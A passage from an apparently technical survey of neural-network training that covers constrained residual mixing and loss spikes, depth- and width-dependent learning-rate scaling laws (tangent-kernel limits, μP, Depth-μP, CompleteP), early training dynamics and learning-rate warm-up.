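Constrained mixing on its own gained almost nothing, and adding it to learned reading and writing made no clear difference. At 30 billion parameters, mHC and the version without mixing both had a loss of 1.561, against 1.579 for the model with ordinary residual connections. The improvement therefore does not seem to come from the constrained mixing. Xiangdong Zhang and colleagues, who ran this comparison, were promoting a rival design without mixing, but they reproduced the gain of mHC over the ordinary model.

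Controlling norms in the residual stream also did not prevent all instability. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that loss spikes still occurred in models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters that used mHC. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, where a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. It suppressed them by capping activations and by using slightly older weights to choose the experts.

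Xiangdong Zhang and colleagues caused similar problems by training models with 230 billion parameters at ten times the usual learning rate. The gradient norm spiked to 1.9 million with mHC, while the version without mixing stayed stable. In one case, the extreme values began inside an expert layer. In another, 20 rounds of rescaling left rows that summed to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and mixing increased the signal by nearly 40 per cent.

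There is a further gap in the guarantee, because H depends on the stream X that it mixes. A small change dX changes the mixed stream by

H dX + (dH)X.

The constraint bounds only the first term. In one recorded spike, the gradient through the second term was about nine times as large as the gradient through the first. It was unclear whether the mathematics or rounding errors caused this. When the mixing matrix is the identity, dH is zero, so no gradient flows through the second term.

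## Setting the learning rate for a given depth and width

A network with well-chosen initial weights still fails to train if the learning rate is too high. Engineers usually find a good rate by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute for large models. They would rather calculate how the rate changes with depth and width, or tune it on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

### What the initial tangent kernel predicts

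If a very wide network's tangent kernel stays constant during training and the squared loss is summed over m training inputs, the learning rate must stay below 2/λ_max. Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the m × m matrix Θ of kernel entries. At half this limit, one step removes the error along the top eigenvector but reduces the error along the bottom one by only a fraction 1/κ, where the condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. The number of steps needed for training is therefore roughly proportional to κ.

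Xiao and colleagues calculate how both numbers change with depth. Adding a layer changes each kernel entry according to

Θ_next = K + s × Θ.

K is the covariance of the two inputs' pre-activations in the new layer, and it comes from the new layer's own weights. The second term passes on the contributions of the earlier layers, multiplied by the slope s of the correlation map. For an input paired with itself, K = q* and s = χ₁, so the diagonal entry after L layers is q*(1 + χ₁ + … + χ₁^(L−1)). In units of q*, this gives:

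| Layers | χ₁ = 0.95 | χ₁ = 1 | χ₁ = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 100 | 2,610 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 200 | 346,000 |

In a deep network, the entries for pairs of different inputs approach a common value r. If the diagonal entries equal p, the largest eigenvalue is p + (m − 1)r and all the others are p − r.

In the ordered phase, where χ₁ < 1, both p and r converge to q*/(1 − χ₁). The largest eigenvalue approaches m times this value, so the highest usable learning rate stays roughly constant with depth. But the difference p − r shrinks in proportion to Lχ₁^L, so κ grows exponentially. The top eigenvector has equal entries for all inputs, so the network learns the average label quickly but learns how the labels differ extremely slowly. At χ₁ = 0.95, going from 100 to 200 layers hardly changes the limit on the learning rate but multiplies the number of steps needed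 by about 84.

At the edge of chaos, p = Lq*. For different inputs and a smooth activation, the distance 1 − c falls as 1/l, and the slope of the correlation map at layer l is about 1 − 2/l. The recursion for r is then

r_next ≈ q* + (1 − 2/l)r,

which has the solution r = lq*/3. The largest eigenvalue is (m + 2)q*L/3, so the highest usable rate falls as 1/L. The other eigenvalues are 2q*L/3, which gives κ = (m + 2)/2 at any large depth. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05 and a loss averaged over 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1 with 100 layers and 0.01 with 1,000. He-initialised ReLU networks follow the same 1/L law, with κ = (m + 3)/3.

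In the chaotic phase, where χ₁ > 1, p grows exponentially with depth while r stays finite. In a deep enough network, the kernel is therefore close to p times the identity matrix, κ approaches 1, and the highest usable learning rate falls as χ₁^(−L). With many training inputs, the network has to be deeper before this happens, because (m − 1)r makes up most of the largest eigenvalue until p exceeds it. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05, χ₁ = 1.05 and 1,000 inputs, p exceeds (m − 1)r at roughly 130 layers.

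Xiao and colleagues tested the limit in ten-layer networks with different weight variances. Training broke down at about the predicted multiple of 1/λ_max, but they are inconsistent about what that multiple is. They define the predicted rate as 2/λ_max, yet put the boundary at twice that rate. Because all the networks had the same depth, the experiment supports the dependence on λ_max but does not directly test the 1/L law.

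These rates assume the scaling used in tangent-kernel theory, which draws weights with variance 1 and divides by √N in the forward pass. Ordinary code instead includes the 1/√N in the initial weights. The network computes the same function at initialisation, but its tangent kernel is about N times larger, so the learning-rate limit at the edge of chaos falls as 1/(L × N).

### Good conditioning without generalisation

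With a condition number of 1, gradient descent removes all errors at the same rate, but this does not ensure that the network generalises. In a chaotic network, a step on one input hardly affects the output for another, so the network memorises its training examples and learns nothing about new ones.

The mean predictor makes this precise. When training is complete, the expected outputs on test inputs are

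Θ_test,train × Θ_train,train⁻¹ × Y,

where Y contains the training labels, shifted to have mean zero. In the chaotic phase, the first matrix stays finite and its entries become equal, while the inverse shrinks exponentially. The test outputs therefore tend to zero in proportion to L(s*/χ₁)^L, where s* is the slope of the correlation map at its fixed point c*. With χ₁ = 1.05 and s* = 0.95, the depth scale of this decay is only 10 layers. At the edge of chaos the outputs shrink as 1/L, which is slow enough for networks with thousands of layers to generalise. In the ordered phase they approach a limit that still depends on the data, so these networks can generalise if anyone can train them.

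Xiao and colleagues checked this by training convolutional networks on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, with 400 combinations of depth and weight variance, at a tenth of the predicted maximum learning rate. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training images but only about 10 per cent on new ones, which is chance level. A well-conditioned kernel therefore predicts that a wide network will fit its training data at the right learning rate, but not that it will generalise. Pooling, which averages over image positions before the last layer, modestly increases the depth at which chaotic networks can still generalise. In the other two settings, it multiplies κ by the number of positions averaged.

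### The size of the first step

The kernel describes only the output, but a step can also change the hidden layers so much that the calculation at initialisation no longer applies. In *Depth Dependence of μP Learning Rates in ReLU MLPs*, Jelassi, Hanin and colleagues (2023) therefore ask how large the learning rate can be if the average change in hidden pre-activations after the first step must be the same at every depth. They study ReLU networks with He initialisation in the hidden layers and a much smaller variance of 1/N² for the output weights. With that choice, hidden neurons still change noticeably in very wide networks.

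Consider the effect of one step on the pre-activations at layer l for the same input. The update to an earlier layer k is −η × error × δₖhᵀ, where δₖ here is the derivative of the output with respect to layer k's pre-activations. Applied to the input h again, it gives −η × error × ‖h‖² × δₖ. This change travels forward through the Jacobian J from layer k to layer l. Since backpropagation gives δₖ = Jᵀδ_l, layer k changes the pre-activations at layer l by

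−η × error × ‖h‖² × JJᵀδ_l.

If J were an isometry, JJᵀ would be the identity. All l layers would contribute the same vector, the total change would be proportional to ηl, and the mean squared change to η²l². With Gaussian weights, the squared singular values of J still have a mean of 1, but JJᵀδ_l has a mean squared length that depends on their fourth powers, and the mean fourth power grows in proportion to the number of layers between k and l. This adds another factor of l:

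mean squared change ∝ η²l³.

Keeping it constant up to the last layer requires η ∝ L^(−3/2). Going from 8 to 32 layers therefore cuts the learning rate eightfold, for instance from 0.1 to 0.0125.

Jelassi and colleagues prove the cubic law with three linked recursions. The first quantity increases by a constant amount per layer, so it grows as l. The second increases by an amount proportional to the first, so it grows as l². The third, the mean squared change, increases by an amount proportional to the second, so it grows as l³. The proof covers a single step on a single input and requires L/N to stay bounded. The paper contains no experiments and does not show that L^(−3/2) is the best rate for a whole training run.

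The output changes by only about ηL, so the kernel gives a weaker limit on the learning rate. At a rate proportional to 1/L, the output change stays constant, but the changes in hidden pre-activations grow as √L. These hidden changes are negligible in tangent-kernel theory because, under its scaling, the change in each hidden neuron vanishes as the width grows. For orthogonal linear networks, both criteria give 1/L, which matches the learning rate in Hu and colleagues' theorem.

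Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, extend the −3/2 law to convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers. They fix the average squared change over all layers instead of the change in each layer. They measure depth as the number of sequential updates along the network's main path, so a transformer block counts as two, one for attention and one for the MLP. Their proof for transformers assumes, among other things, that layer normalisation keeps small changes stable as they pass through the blocks.

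In the experiments, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss after one epoch was fitted as a power of depth. Across three architectures and three image datasets, the exponents ranged from −1.18 to −1.57, with a mean of −1.38. Switching from SGD to Adam weakened the dependence, giving exponents of −1.21 for a convolutional network and −1.27 for a residual one.

They also tuned a vision transformer at one depth and used the −3/2 law to predict the best learning rate at other depths. The median prediction was off by a factor of about 1.14, compared with 2.06 when they reused the original rate unchanged. The rule is evidently useful for such networks, even though most measured exponents are a little closer to zero than −3/2.

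### Searching for the largest workable rate

Iyer, Hanin and Rolnick (2023), in *Maximal Initial Learning Rates in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure the limit directly. They call a learning rate workable if a network trained at that constant rate matches the accuracy of a linear classifier within ten epochs, which means 92.5 per cent on MNIST and 34 per cent on CIFAR-10. A binary search finds the largest workable rate for a given set of initial weights:

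1. Start with a lower limit of zero and an upper limit that is clearly too high.
2. Train the network from its initial weights at the midpoint.
3. If it reaches the threshold, raise the lower limit to the midpoint. Otherwise, lower the upper limit to the midpoint.
4. Repeat five times, which narrows the interval to 1/32 of its original length.

They used SGD and He initialisation in ReLU networks with 5 to 30 layers of constant width, and repeated the search for 25 initialisations of each architecture. In sufficiently wide networks, the largest workable rate followed

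η_max ∝ (L × N)^(−α), with α ≈ 0.7.

For networks at least eight times as wide as they were deep, the fitted α was between 0.69 and 0.76 on both datasets. Networks with different ratios of width to depth fell on the same line. Going from 8 to 32 layers at fixed width reduces the largest workable rate by a factor of 2.6. If the width also quadruples, L × N rises sixteenfold and the rate falls by a factor of 7.

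To obtain the law, Iyer and colleagues trained the input layer at a hundredth of the rate used for the other layers. Freezing that layer gave essentially the same results, but training it at the full rate broke the power law in the smaller networks. The law also breaks down in narrow networks. On one of the two datasets, the fitted exponent fell to 0.48 for networks only twice as wide as deep, and the points no longer lay close to a line. These networks needed much lower rates than the law predicts, and some did not match the linear classifier at any rate tested.

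The choice of threshold matters little in wide networks. On MNIST, thresholds of 20 and 80 per cent gave the same largest learning rate. In narrow networks, the stricter threshold gave a lower rate.

Iyer and colleagues also prove that the expected sharpness at initialisation is at most proportional to L × N. The sum of the Hessian's squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, so the largest eigenvalue is at most the square root of that sum, and they calculate that the sum's mean grows as (L × N)². A learning rate of 2/sharpness therefore falls no faster than 1/(L × N) on average. They have no theoretical explanation for the measured exponent, which was 0.7 but smaller on random Gaussian data. A possible reason is that training can succeed after an initial overshoot, since the largest workable rate was above 2/sharpness in every network compared.

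| Criterion | Parameterisation | Regime | Rate proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error does not diverge (Xiao and colleagues) | Tangent-kernel scaling | Infinite width, edge of chaos | L^(−1) |
| First step changes hidden pre-activations by a fixed amount (Jelassi and colleagues) | He, with output-weight variance 1/N² | One input, one step, L/N bounded | L^(−3/2) |
| Lowest training loss after one epoch (Wu and colleagues) | Fan-in rules, with smaller weights in the branches of residual networks | Image classifiers of practical size | L^(−1.2) to L^(−1.6) |
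| Matches a linear classifier within ten epochs (Iyer and colleagues) | He, with a slow input layer | 5 to 30 layers, width several times the depth | (L × N)^(−0.7) |

The exponents differ because each row uses a different criterion. The first row limits changes in the output, and the second limits changes in hidden neurons, which move more. The last row measures whether a network eventually learns, even if its first steps are erratic. When width and depth grow together, the last law becomes L^(−1.4), but half of that dependence comes from the width. The L^(−3/2) rate in the second row does not depend on width, so the two laws differ despite their similar exponents.

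When making a plain ReLU network deeper, scaling the learning rate as L^(−3/2) is the cautious choice. The law of Iyer and colleagues is better suited to estimating the rate at which training will fail. They found that the largest workable rate could make training unstable later, so it is not necessarily the best one.

### Reusing a learning rate at a larger width

One can scale the parts of a network so that the best learning rate stays the same across models, instead of correcting the rate for each new one. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced such a scheme for width in 2021, called the maximal update parameterisation (μP). It keeps the size of each layer's signal, and the size of the signal's change per step, independent of width.

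With Adam, each step changes every weight by about η, whatever the size of the gradient. A hidden neuron sums N weighted inputs. If the changes to its N weights all push the sum in the same direction, its pre-activation moves by about ηN, so the rate for hidden weights must fall as 1/N. The embedding layer of a language model looks up one vector per token, with no sum over N terms, so its rate can stay constant. Practitioners tune the base rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one.

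The proofs cover only simple networks. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, study a linear network with one trainable matrix. Under conditions on the data, they prove that the extra loss caused by reusing the rate from a finite width becomes negligible compared with the difference in loss between the widths, as long as the number of training steps grows more slowly than √N. They also construct a dataset on which the best rate converges with width but the extra loss does not become negligible in this sense, so convergence of the best rate does not guarantee useful transfer.

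The argument behind μP explains less of its practical success than one might expect. The derivation assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as width grows, that updates align fully with the signals they act on, and that the dataset does not grow. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) point out that none of these assumptions holds in ordinary language model training. They identified four differences between μP and the standard parameterisation for transformers trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all of μP's benefit came from its higher learning rate for the embedding layer. Adding this feature alone to the standard parameterisation made it transfer about as well as μP, and removing it from μP brought back training instabilities.

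### Deeper networks with one layer per branch

μP fixes the best rate across widths but not across depths. Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023), in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*, show this for convolutional residual networks trained for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. When they also multiplied every residual branch by 1/√L, the best rate stayed nearly the same across both widths and depths. It also transferred in vision transformers trained with Adam, with or without layer normalisation. Normalisation without the 1/√L factor made the best rate more stable too, but less reliably in the convolutional networks.

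The 1/√L factor keeps the signal's length bounded at initialisation, as calculated earlier for residual branches, but it also determines the learning rate. *Tensor Programs VI* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a linear network of one neuron per layer, in which each block multiplies its input by 1 + w/√L. As in the argument for Fixup, the updates of different blocks add up instead of cancelling, so each block may change by only about 1/L per step, which allows w to change by about 1/√L.

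With Adam, whose steps don't depend on the size of the gradient, this requires a learning rate proportional to 1/√L. With SGD the learning rate can stay constant, because the branch multiplier already scales the gradient by 1/√L. The combination of branch multiplier and learning rates is called Depth-μP.

Smaller multipliers can also keep training stable. If the multiplier is L^(−a) and the weights change by L^(−b) per step, the network's output changes by a constant amount whenever a + b = 1. The network is stable at the start if a is at least ½. Yang and colleagues choose a = ½ because a larger a makes the signal change so smoothly from block to block that neighbouring layers become redundant. They prove that a = b = ½ is the best choice by these criteria for branches with one layer, taking the width to infinity first and then the depth.

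Bordelon and colleagues derive equations for training in the limit of infinite width and depth, in which hidden features keep changing at a finite rate. Two large networks then train alike because both approximate the same limit. In their experiments, the outputs of wide networks of depth L approached a proxy for this limit with an error proportional to 1/L. Sharing a limit is a good reason to expect large networks to have similar best learning rates, but the derivation does not prove anything about the best rate itself.

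A constant SGD rate differs from the −3/2 law that Wu and colleagues derive for residual networks with branches shrunk by the same factor, partly because they apply the factor in a different place. They shrink the initial weights by 1/√L instead of multiplying the branch output. Both networks compute the same function at the start, but a given SGD step changes the function L times as much when the weights are shrunk, so a constant rate with the output multiplier corresponds to a rate of 1/L with shrunken weights. The remaining factor of √L is a real disagreement. Yang and colleagues consider the −3/2 rule unsuitable for residual networks, but the exponents measured for residual networks with SGD and no normalisation, between −1.36 and −1.57, are closer to −3/2 than to −1.

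### Two or more layers per branch

Yang and colleagues report a negative result for networks whose branches contain several layers, as a transformer's do. In their experiments with two-layer branches and with a transformer, the best settings shifted with depth, and they argue that any rule of this type will have some such limitation.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, trace the difference to an extra term. Take a branch m × a₂a₁x, where m is the multiplier and both weights start at about 1. If one step changes the weights by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the branch changes by

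m × (a₂Δ₁ + a₁Δ₂ + Δ₁Δ₂) × x.

The first two terms have to be about 1/L so that L branches together change the output by a constant amount. In a network with 100 branches and m = 1/√L = 0.1, each weight may therefore change by about 0.1. The first two terms are then 0.01 each, but the product term is only 0.001. The product terms of all 100 branches add up to 0.1, and this total shrinks as depth grows. Training therefore updates the two layers of each branch in a very deep network almost as if they did not interact. To keep the product term as large as the others, the weights must change by about as much as their initial size, which requires m = 1/L = 0.01.

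*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this multiplier in CompleteP, a parameterisation for transformers. CompleteP is named for its aim that every layer should keep learning nonlinearly, rather than behave like a linear approximation around its starting weights. With branches multiplied by 1/L, the AdamW learning rate for hidden layers does not depend on depth, though it still falls as 1/N with width. CompleteP also adjusts the weight decay with width, and Adam's small stabilising constant ε with both width and depth.

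For a model tuned at 8 layers, the main rules for a 32-layer model of the same width are:

| Rule | Multiply each branch by | Multiply the learning rate by |
|---|---|---|
| −3/2 law, plain ReLU network | No branches | 1/8 |
| Depth-μP with SGD | 1/2 | 1 |
| Depth-μP with Adam | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| CompleteP with AdamW | 1/4 | 1 |

Dey and colleagues compared four parameterisations in language models with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens. As depth changed, the best learning rate and initial weight size stayed stable with CompleteP but shifted with the standard parameterisation, μP and 1/√L branches. In longer runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the loss depended much less on the learning rate, but CompleteP still gave the lowest loss when the researchers reused the rate tuned at two layers.

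For models with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, CompleteP reached a given loss with 11.8 per cent less computation than μP when each used its best ratio of width to depth, and with 34.4 per cent less at 179 layers. CompleteP also made very deep, narrow models more competitive. A width only ten times the depth was still close to optimal, whereas developers often use a ratio of about 100. Badly scaled learning rates probably explain part of the apparent disadvantage of deep models in earlier comparisons.

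Zheng and colleagues likewise found that scaling residual branches by 1/L gave more reliable transfer than scaling them by 1/√L in models similar to GPT-2. They derive conditions for stable updates for one gradient step in a linear residual network, then extend the derivation to nonlinear networks and several steps under further assumptions. Their evidence that the best learning rate stays constant comes from experiments.

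Not all the evidence favours 1/L. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a test of Depth-μP in language models with 8 to 24 layers and a width of 128 times the depth. The best learning rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24 without Depth-μP, but stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 with it. The best losses were about the same either way, so Depth-μP reduced the need for tuning but did not improve the model. This experiment used a variant of Muon, an optimiser that makes the singular values of each weight update nearly equal, and covered only a threefold range of depths. The experiments with CompleteP used AdamW and a 64-fold range, so both results can be right.

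It also remains unclear whether scaling residual branches by 1/L makes neighbouring layers redundant. At initialisation, the random contributions of the L branches add up to only about 1/√L, so a very deep network starts close to the identity. CompleteP's lower losses suggest that any such redundancy matters less for transformers than losing the interaction between layers within a branch. ReZero's trainable branch scales also ended up close to 1/L in transformers.

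### Bounds that hold beyond the initial weights

*On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (Wong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) justifies scaling each residual branch by 1/L without assumptions about the initial weights. The proof bounds how fast the gradient can change as the weights change, where the size of a weight change is the largest change in any block. It requires the derivatives of each branch to have bounds that do not depend on depth.

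Each block then multiplies a small change in its input by at most 1 + C/L for some constant C, and L blocks multiply it by at most

(1 + C/L)^L ≤ e^C.

Changing one block's weights thus changes the output by at most order 1/L, and changing the weights of all L blocks changes it by at most order 1. The second derivatives of the output consist of L terms that involve a single block, each of order 1/L, and about L² terms that involve two different blocks, each of order 1/L². Each group sums to order 1, so the curvature of the loss has a bound that does not depend on depth. With unscaled branches, the corresponding bound grows exponentially with depth.

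For a step of length η in the direction of steepest descent, the loss falls by at least η × G − ½η² × S, where G is the size of the gradient and S is the bound on curvature. This guaranteed decrease is largest at η = G/S, which is the recommended learning rate. By the theorem, S stays constant as depth grows, but the recommended rate stays constant only if G does too, which Wong and colleagues do not prove. The argument applies at fixed width and covers branches, including attention branches, with any fixed number of layers.

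Tests of the rule used GPT-2 models of width 256 with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on about 315 million tokens. With Muon and with MOGA, a family of optimisers that normalise each weight update in an adjustable way, the best learning rate was nearly the same at all depths. With AdamW, it was half as high at the largest depths. The tests covered only six learning rates, each 2 or 2.5 times the one before, so they could not have detected smaller shifts. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, all three versions of MOGA had the same best rate with 8, 16 and 32 blocks.

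The bound is a worst case, so it shows that 1/L branches are sufficient to control the curvature, but they may not be necessary. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not explain why the larger 1/√L branches of Depth-μP also allow a learning rate to transfer in networks with one layer per branch.

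## Following the first steps of training

The first gradient step changes the weights, and so changes the tangent kernel and the sharpness from their values at initialisation. In some networks these changes stay negligible throughout training, but in others the initial sharpness is misleading after a single step.

### Why the tangent kernel stays constant at infinite width

Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, analyse a linear network that is small enough to follow by hand. It has N hidden neurons, a single input of 1 and the output

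f = (u₁v₁ + … + u_N v_N)/√N.

The weights u and v start as independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and the factor 1/√N is the usual tangent-kernel scaling. The kernel has only one entry, Θ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/N, which starts close to 2 in a wide network. If the target is 0, the loss is ½f², and a gradient step changes each uᵢ by −ηfvᵢ/√N and each vᵢ by −ηfuᵢ/√N. Substituting these changes into f and Θ gives

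f_next = f × (1 − ηΘ + η²f²/N)

Θ_next = Θ + (ηf²/N) × (ηΘ − 4).

Each weight changes by about 1/√N. All N changes push the output in the same direction, so the size of the output's change does not depend on width. The kernel Θ is an average of squared weights. The step raises some squares and lowers others, and these effects nearly cancel, so the kernel changes by only about 1/N. At infinite width the kernel stays constant, and every step multiplies the output by the same factor, 1 − ηΘ.

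In a deep network, each layer's contribution to the kernel depends on the weights of all the other layers, so a training step that updates every layer changes each contribution through many weights at once. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2020) cites a theorem by Hanin and Nica that, for ReLU networks with He initialisation, both the kernel's variance across random networks and its change in one step depend exponentially on L/N.

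The log-normal law for signal lengths explains the variance. Each layer contributes to the kernel Θ the squared length of its input times the squared length of the error at its output, and this product contains one random factor from nearly every layer. Its logarithm therefore has a variance of about 5L/N, and the mean of Θ² is about e^(5L/N) times the square of the mean of Θ. At L/N = 0.1 this factor is 1.65, so the kernel's standard deviation across networks is about 80 per cent of its mean.

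### Kernel drift in the ordered and chaotic phases

Seleznova and Kutyniok measured the same ratio in ReLU and tanh networks with widths from 50 to 500, using 200 random initialisations for each setting. The ratio stayed close to 1 at every depth in the ordered phase but grew exponentially with L/N in the chaotic phase. At the edge of chaos, with a bias variance of 1, the kernel's standard deviation stayed below its mean even in very deep networks.

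They then trained networks of width 256 on 128 MNIST digits by gradient descent on the squared error, for up to 100,000 steps, and measured how far the kernel matrix had moved relative to its initial size. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for all the networks, low enough to stay below the theoretical maximum for each one.

| Phase | Movement of the kernel during training |
|---|---|
| Ordered | Small at every depth |
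| Edge of chaos | Larger, but well below the kernel's initial size |
| Chaotic | Large, and growing with depth |

The initial kernel describes training well in shallow networks and in the ordered phase. But most ordered networks with 20 layers failed to reach a low training loss, so the description was accurate partly because these networks learned little. The initial kernel describes training poorly in deep chaotic networks. Xiao and colleagues' prediction that the kernel of such a network is well conditioned applies only when L/N is very small.

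### Four kinds of early behaviour

Kalra and Barkeshli express the learning rate as η = c/λ₀, where λ₀ is the sharpness at initialisation, so the limit for a quadratic loss is c = 2. To see what happens in real networks, they trained ReLU networks with squared error and SGD in batches of 512, without normalisation, and watched the loss and the sharpness during the first ten steps. They counted a run as diverging if the loss, which started at around 1, exceeded 100,000. Two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave the following ranges of c:

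| Early behaviour | Depth 5, width 512 | Depth 10, width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and sharpness both fall | Below 2.82 | Below 36.75 |
| Loss rises before falling, sharpness falls | 2.82 to 5.65 | 36.75 to 39.39 |
| Loss and sharpness both rise before falling | 5.65 to 17.14 | 39.39 to 48.50 |
| Loss diverges | Above 17.14 | Above 48.50 |

The classical limit of 2 predicts fairly well when the loss starts to rise in the shallow, wide network, but in the deep, narrow one the loss still falls smoothly at 18 times that limit. The shallow network diverges at about six times the learning rate at which its loss first rises, whereas the deep one diverges at only 1.3 times its own corresponding rate. Raising the learning rate slightly past the point where the loss spikes could therefore easily make the deep network diverge.

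These two networks differ in both depth and width. Kalra and Barkeshli also varied depth and width separately in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, averaging over ten initialisations. The value of c at which the loss begins to rise increased with depth and decreased with width. This helps explain why Iyer and colleagues found that the largest workable learning rate exceeded 2/sharpness in every network they compared.

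A temporary rise in the loss is often called a catapult. To check whether the weights jump over a ridge into another valley during a catapult, Kalra and Barkeshli computed the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the weights after the catapult. They found a ridge on this line only at learning rates where the sharpness rose as well as the loss.

### Why the classical limit fails in narrow networks

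The limit c = 2 is derived for constant curvature. In the small linear network, Θ serves as the curvature, and we can track its changes. Suppose f = 1, Θ = 2 and η = 1.2, so that ηΘ = 2.4, above the classical limit.

| Hidden neurons | Loss after one step, relative to the start | Θ after one step | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.04 | Loss keeps falling |
| 1,000 | 1.96 | 1.998 | Loss peaks at 73 times its initial value after 8 steps, then falls |
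| Infinite | 1.96 | 2 | Loss almost doubles at every step |

With two neurons, the first step almost halves Θ. This puts the learning rate well below the limit before the second step, and the loss never rises. With 1,000 neurons, Θ barely changes until the output is large, because its change is proportional to f²/N. The loss grows until Θ falls below 2/η ≈ 1.67, then shrinks. After 13 steps, the loss is about half its initial value and Θ has settled near 1.22. At infinite width, nothing lowers Θ, so training diverges. In the finite networks, Θ can fall only while ηΘ is below 4, and training diverges above that value.

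The model reproduces the direction of the effect but only a small part of its size. With typical random weights, the first step raises the loss on average once ηΘ exceeds 2.09 in networks with ten neurons and 2.38 in networks with two. In terms of the sharpness, which is at least as large as Θ here, the threshold for one network with two neurons was c = 3.74, still far below the 36.75 of the ten-layer network. The model has only two layers of weights, so it leaves out any effect of additional depth.

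The effect also depends on the output at initialisation. If f starts at zero and has a nonzero target y, the first step changes the error from −y to (ηΘ − 1)y, so the loss rises when ηΘ > 2, whatever the width. Kalra and Barkeshli found the same in eight-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. When they set the last layer to zero, or subtracted the initial output from the network's output, the threshold no longer depended on depth or width. Shrinking the initial output without making it zero did not remove this dependence.

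The value c = 2 still marks a boundary. Kalra and Barkeshli measured the sharpness again after the first fluctuations had died down. At every depth and width tested, it hardly depended on the learning rate below c ≈ 2 but dropped steeply above that value. A learning rate above the classical limit can thus lead a deep network to a flatter region without a visible spike in the loss.

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the smallest c at which the loss rises in wide networks is between 4 and 8 instead of 2, and the measurements are noisier. Kalra and Barkeshli restrict their claims to small depth-to-width ratios, below about 1/16 for fully connected networks, because random fluctuations dominate above that. With 16 layers, the sharpness became noisy at widths of about 64 or less under squared error, and at about 256 under cross-entropy. The log-normal law makes this restriction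 plausible, since it implies that at L/N = 1/16 the squared length of a signal typically differs between networks by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction.

### What learning-rate warm-up does

Warm-up usually increases the learning rate linearly from zero to a target value. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, found that its main benefit is to let a network tolerate a higher target. Warm-up does this by reducing the sharpness before the learning rate reaches the target.

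In networks with large initial outputs, such as ReLU networks with He initialisation and no normalisation, the sharpness falls by itself at first, and a slow warm-up gives it time to do so. In networks with small initial outputs, such as those under μP, the sharpness tends to rise. The growing learning rate then meets the shrinking limit of 2/sharpness, and the loss spikes. A simplified model describes the recovery, with x as the displacement along the most curved direction and λ as the sharpness:

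x_next = (1 − ηλ)x

λ_next = λ + η(α − βx²).

Here α is the natural trend of the sharpness and β is a positive constant. When ηλ exceeds 2, x grows with every step. Once x² exceeds α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and when it drops below 2/η, x shrinks again. A slow warm-up crosses the limit only slightly each time, so the spikes stay small. A sudden jump to the target learning rate can cause a spike from which the network never recovers.

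In residual networks trained with SGD for 100,000 steps, accuracy depended mainly on the target learning rate and only slightly on the length of the warm-up. Networks that started in a flat region reached their best accuracy without warm-up, although warm-up widened the range of target learning rates that worked.

Adam needs warm-up more than SGD does. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights whose first gradients happen to be near zero take disproportionately large steps. The relevant sharpness is that of the loss after this rescaling, and its limit is

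(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ sets how long Adam remembers past gradients. With the common value of 0.9 and η = 0.001, the limit is 38,000. In a fully connected network with the standard parameterisation, the rescaled sharpness started at around a million. A large spike also leaves a lasting mark, because Adam keeps dividing by the gradients of the spike and its steps stay small long afterwards. In failed runs, Kalra and Barkeshli often found layers or residual blocks that output only zeros, so that gradients vanished and training could not resume. Starting Adam's running average at the square of the first gradient, instead of at zero, reduced the initial rescaled sharpness by a factor of about 30 at common settings. It also prevented failures at learning rates where ordinary Adam broke down.

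Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, offer a theoretical reason for warm-up. They assume that the sharpness is at most H₀ + H₁ × (loss − lowest possible loss), where H₀ and H₁ are constants. The safe learning rate then rises as the loss falls. They prove that, under this condition, gradient descent converges faster with such a rising rate than with a fixed one. They also prove that the condition holds for some simple networks. In language models with 70 to 410 million parameters, an estimate of the curvature fell roughly in proportion to the loss early in training.

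In the 70-million-parameter model, this early phase accounted for about 20 per cent of the total reduction in loss. It ended at the same loss for every learning rate and both initialisations tested. The curvature started higher when the initial weights were scaled with depth, a common practice in language models, and this may be one reason such models need warm-up. The result conflicts somewhat with the 2024 warm-up study, in which standard transformers are among the networks whose sharpness rises from the start.

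### How far warm-up can rescue a poor start

Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained language models with 60 to 350 million parameters, using warm-ups of different lengths followed by a constant learning rate. Some settings failed with a short warm-up but trained successfully with a longer one. The shortest successful warm-up was longer for higher target learning rates, larger models and smaller batches.

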